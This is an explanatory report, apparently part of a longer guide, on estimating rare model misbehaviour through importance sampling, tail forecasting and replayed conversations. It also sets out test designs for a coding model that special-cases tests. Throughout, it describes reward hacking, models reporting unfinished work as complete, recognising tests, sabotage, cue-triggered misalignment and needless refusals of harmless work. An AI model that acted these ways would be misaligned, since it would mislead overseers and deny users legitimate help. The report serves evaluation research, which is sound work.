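A test that samples each prompt only a few times can miss behaviour that appears when the same prompt is sampled many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next token, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

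Importance sampling can estimate such rates with less work. Developers sample from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. If $p$ is the model under test, $s$ is the altered model, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a bad output and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

$$\hat b = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{s(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i).$$

Suppose 250 of 500 programs sampled from the altered coding model contain special cases, and the retrained model is 0.0004 times as likely as the altered model to write each of those 250. The estimated rate for the retrained model is then $250 \times 0.0004 / 500$, or one in 5,000. Sampling 500 programs directly from the retrained model would find no special cases about 90% of the time.

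Angell and colleagues altered their models by adding a vector to their internal activity. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000, and the method also worked for sycophancy. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason first. For the coding model, the version from before retraining might serve as the altered model, since it special-cases 20% of the time, but the estimate would be unreliable if the retrained model cheats in ways the old version almost never did.

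An accurate estimate of how often a model misbehaves on one prompt may be a poor guide to how often it misbehaves on another. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. When Angell and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning, the chance rose to 19%.

To deal with such variation, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, look at the worst prompts in a sample and forecast how bad the worst will be in a larger one. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of bad behaviour that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They found that for large $n$,

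$$-\ln\bigl(-\ln Q(n)\bigr) \approx c + d \ln n,$$

where $c$ and $d$ are constants fitted to the ten worst prompts. Suppose one coding task in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of a special case, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The formula then predicts at least 4.6% for one task in 10,000, and 13% for one in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. In tests of dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later prompts are of the same kind as the tested ones, so its forecasts cover more prompts but not new situations.

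### Replaying real conversations

Kaur stresses that a clean result on test prompts puts no upper limit on how often a model misbehaves elsewhere, unless something links the test prompts to those users will send. Testing on real conversations is one way to strengthen that link. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response, and has the new model write another. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations and predicted how often its models would show 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour after release. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate it later observed.

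The replays also look less like tests than conventional evaluation prompts do. Models can often tell when someone is testing them, and OpenAI notes that this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all of the conventional prompts.

OpenAI does not expect this method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Users may also ask a new model for different things than they asked earlier ones. Outsiders lack access to the private conversations, but a public collection called WildChat gave useful results. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data.

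### Test prompts for the coding model

The coding model's developers could combine several kinds of test, from prompts much like the training data to prompts far from it.

| Kind of test | Example |
|---|---|
| New prompts of the trained kind | Short programming tasks with one faulty test |
| Same behaviour in a new setting | A large software project in which the model can run tools and edit files |
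| Related misconduct | A chance to rewrite the tests, or to report unfinished work as complete |
| Cues from where the model learned the habit | The prompt format of the earlier reinforcement learning tasks |
| Cases where the trained response is wrong | A specification that really does require a different result for one input |
| Real use | Old coding sessions, replayed with the new model |

The test setting should vary in format as well as subject. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to ordinary safety training, Claude improved faster on the temptation tests, even though the tools were useless in the training tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The developers could therefore change the model's assigned name and role, the programming language and the available tools.

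Cues that resemble the training data can trigger misaligned behaviour even when developers have not used inoculation prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when they changed a user's complaint about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model seemed almost entirely repaired, but a prompt asking for answers in the form of Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers tenfold, to 0.41%.

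Retraining can also teach a model to use a good response where it doesn't fit. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports fine-tuning models only on examples that were appropriate in their own context, then testing them in related contexts where the same response was wrong. On gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%, depending on the model. For the coding model, the corresponding mistake would be to leave out a special case that the user needs, such as an exception to a tax rule.

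Three hundred varied prompts for each kind of test, with one answer to each, would be a reasonable start. If all the answers in one kind of test are clean, the upper limit on the behaviour's rate in that kind is about 1%. But one answer is often not enough to classify an individual prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the majority of 20 answers for about 7.5% of prompts. Developers should therefore sample more answers to any prompt that gets a suspicious answer.

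They should also run every test on the model from before retraining. If the old model special-cases 20% of the time on short tasks but misreports unfinished work only 0.2% of the time, 300 clean reports from the new model are little evidence that retraining helped, because the old model would probably have passed too. Kaur recommends comparing the new model with one known to misbehave, especially when experts search for failures by trying one approach after another. If a search would expose 90% of bad models but also find fault with 10% of good ones, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is good by nine. A search that finds fault with every model cannot distinguish good models from bad ones.

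### Side effects and later training

The same tests should include ordinary work, to catch lost skills and needless refusals. Lowet and Kurzeja's add-ons increased refusals of harmless requests by 10–18 percentage points and lowered scores in coding and tool use, while scores in mathematics and general knowledge stayed about the same. These refusals, like the earlier studies of over-refusal, are a reason to include harmless requests that look suspicious. For the coding model, these could be requests to write deliberately faulty tests for a class on debugging.

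Comparison with a control model trained on equally long but unrelated text helps identify what caused any change. Lowet and Kurzeja had Claude write a second set of advice and stories about careful work, with no ethical content. Training on this set made the models easier to attack and less likely to refuse. Without the control, Lowet and Kurzeja would have underestimated the effect of the ethical content, because training on any such text weakened the models' existing defences.

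Developers should repeat the tests after any further training because the behaviour can return, as it partly did in the insecure-code model after supervised repair. They can check for this in advance by training some copies of the repaired model on ordinary programming data and others on a few hundred examples of special-casing. Giving the same training to a model that never had the behaviour shows how much special-casing the new data would cause on its own.

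Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents and high-quality chat data lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that training also aimed to make the model harmless, so it was a weak test of whether the benefits would last. Jose and Stastny cite work by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of similar early training often did not survive later stages or carry over to more realistic tests. Jose and Stastny's own synthetic documents changed what a model said about reward hacking but did not protect it during later training. A developer who wants to know whether the coding model will special-case after its next update has to train a copy and check the programs it writes.
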